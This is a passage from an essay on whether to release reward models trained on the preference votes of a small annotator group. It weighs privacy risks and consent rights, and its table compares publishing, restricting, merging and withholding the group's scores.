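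Collective control is also hardest on a member who objects. If the five members decide by majority, four can vote to release a model that exposes the fifth. That fifth member may well also disagree with the others on the preference pairs, and so have the most influence on the scores.

It seems best to let each party refuse on the matter that concerns it. An annotator should be able to keep their own votes out of the group's model, whatever the community wants. A community with a recognised representative should be able to refuse the use of its name, even if all five annotators agree. The developer should not be able to override either refusal. It should also withhold a model that fails its audit, even if everyone has consented, because members may not foresee what their colleagues could work out about them. Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement with a reward model.

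### Choosing what to release

Restricting access is a possible compromise, but it creates problems for the group as well as the company. APDU makes this point about confidential census data, which officials can use only with special permission and in secure facilities that many rural communities can't reach or afford to staff. A community whose scores are similarly restricted may be unable to check what the company has done on its behalf.

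For the five annotators in the invented example, withholding the separate model is the safest choice on subjects such as religious comfort, at least until the company has recruited more members and repeated the audit. Meanwhile, the company can include the five members' votes in a general model if they agree. It should also tell users that the general scores may not suit the group, so that they know about the gap in representation. On purely factual questions, a separate model would be less risky but would have little purpose.

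The table compares the four options for a group of this size.

| Option | What the group gets | What its members risk | When to choose it | If one member objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores | Its own preferences, which anyone can check | Anyone who knows their names may work out votes, and the company can't recall copies | The group meets the minimum size and passes the audit for every member | Train without that person's votes, then check the size and repeat the audit |
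| Restrict access | Its own preferences, but only in approved uses | Colleagues and fellow members may still have access | Approved users don't know the annotators and can't copy the model | The same as for publishing |
| Merge with another group | A say in broader scores, which may favour the opposite answer | Less than with separate scores, unless the merged group is unanimous | The groups have similar tastes but don't agree on everything | Leave out that person's votes and check that the merged group is still large enough |
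| Withhold the scores | General scores that mostly reflect other people | Little, though their votes may still influence a general model | The audit fails or is inconclusive, or the group is too small | Leave that person's votes out of the general model too, if they ask |
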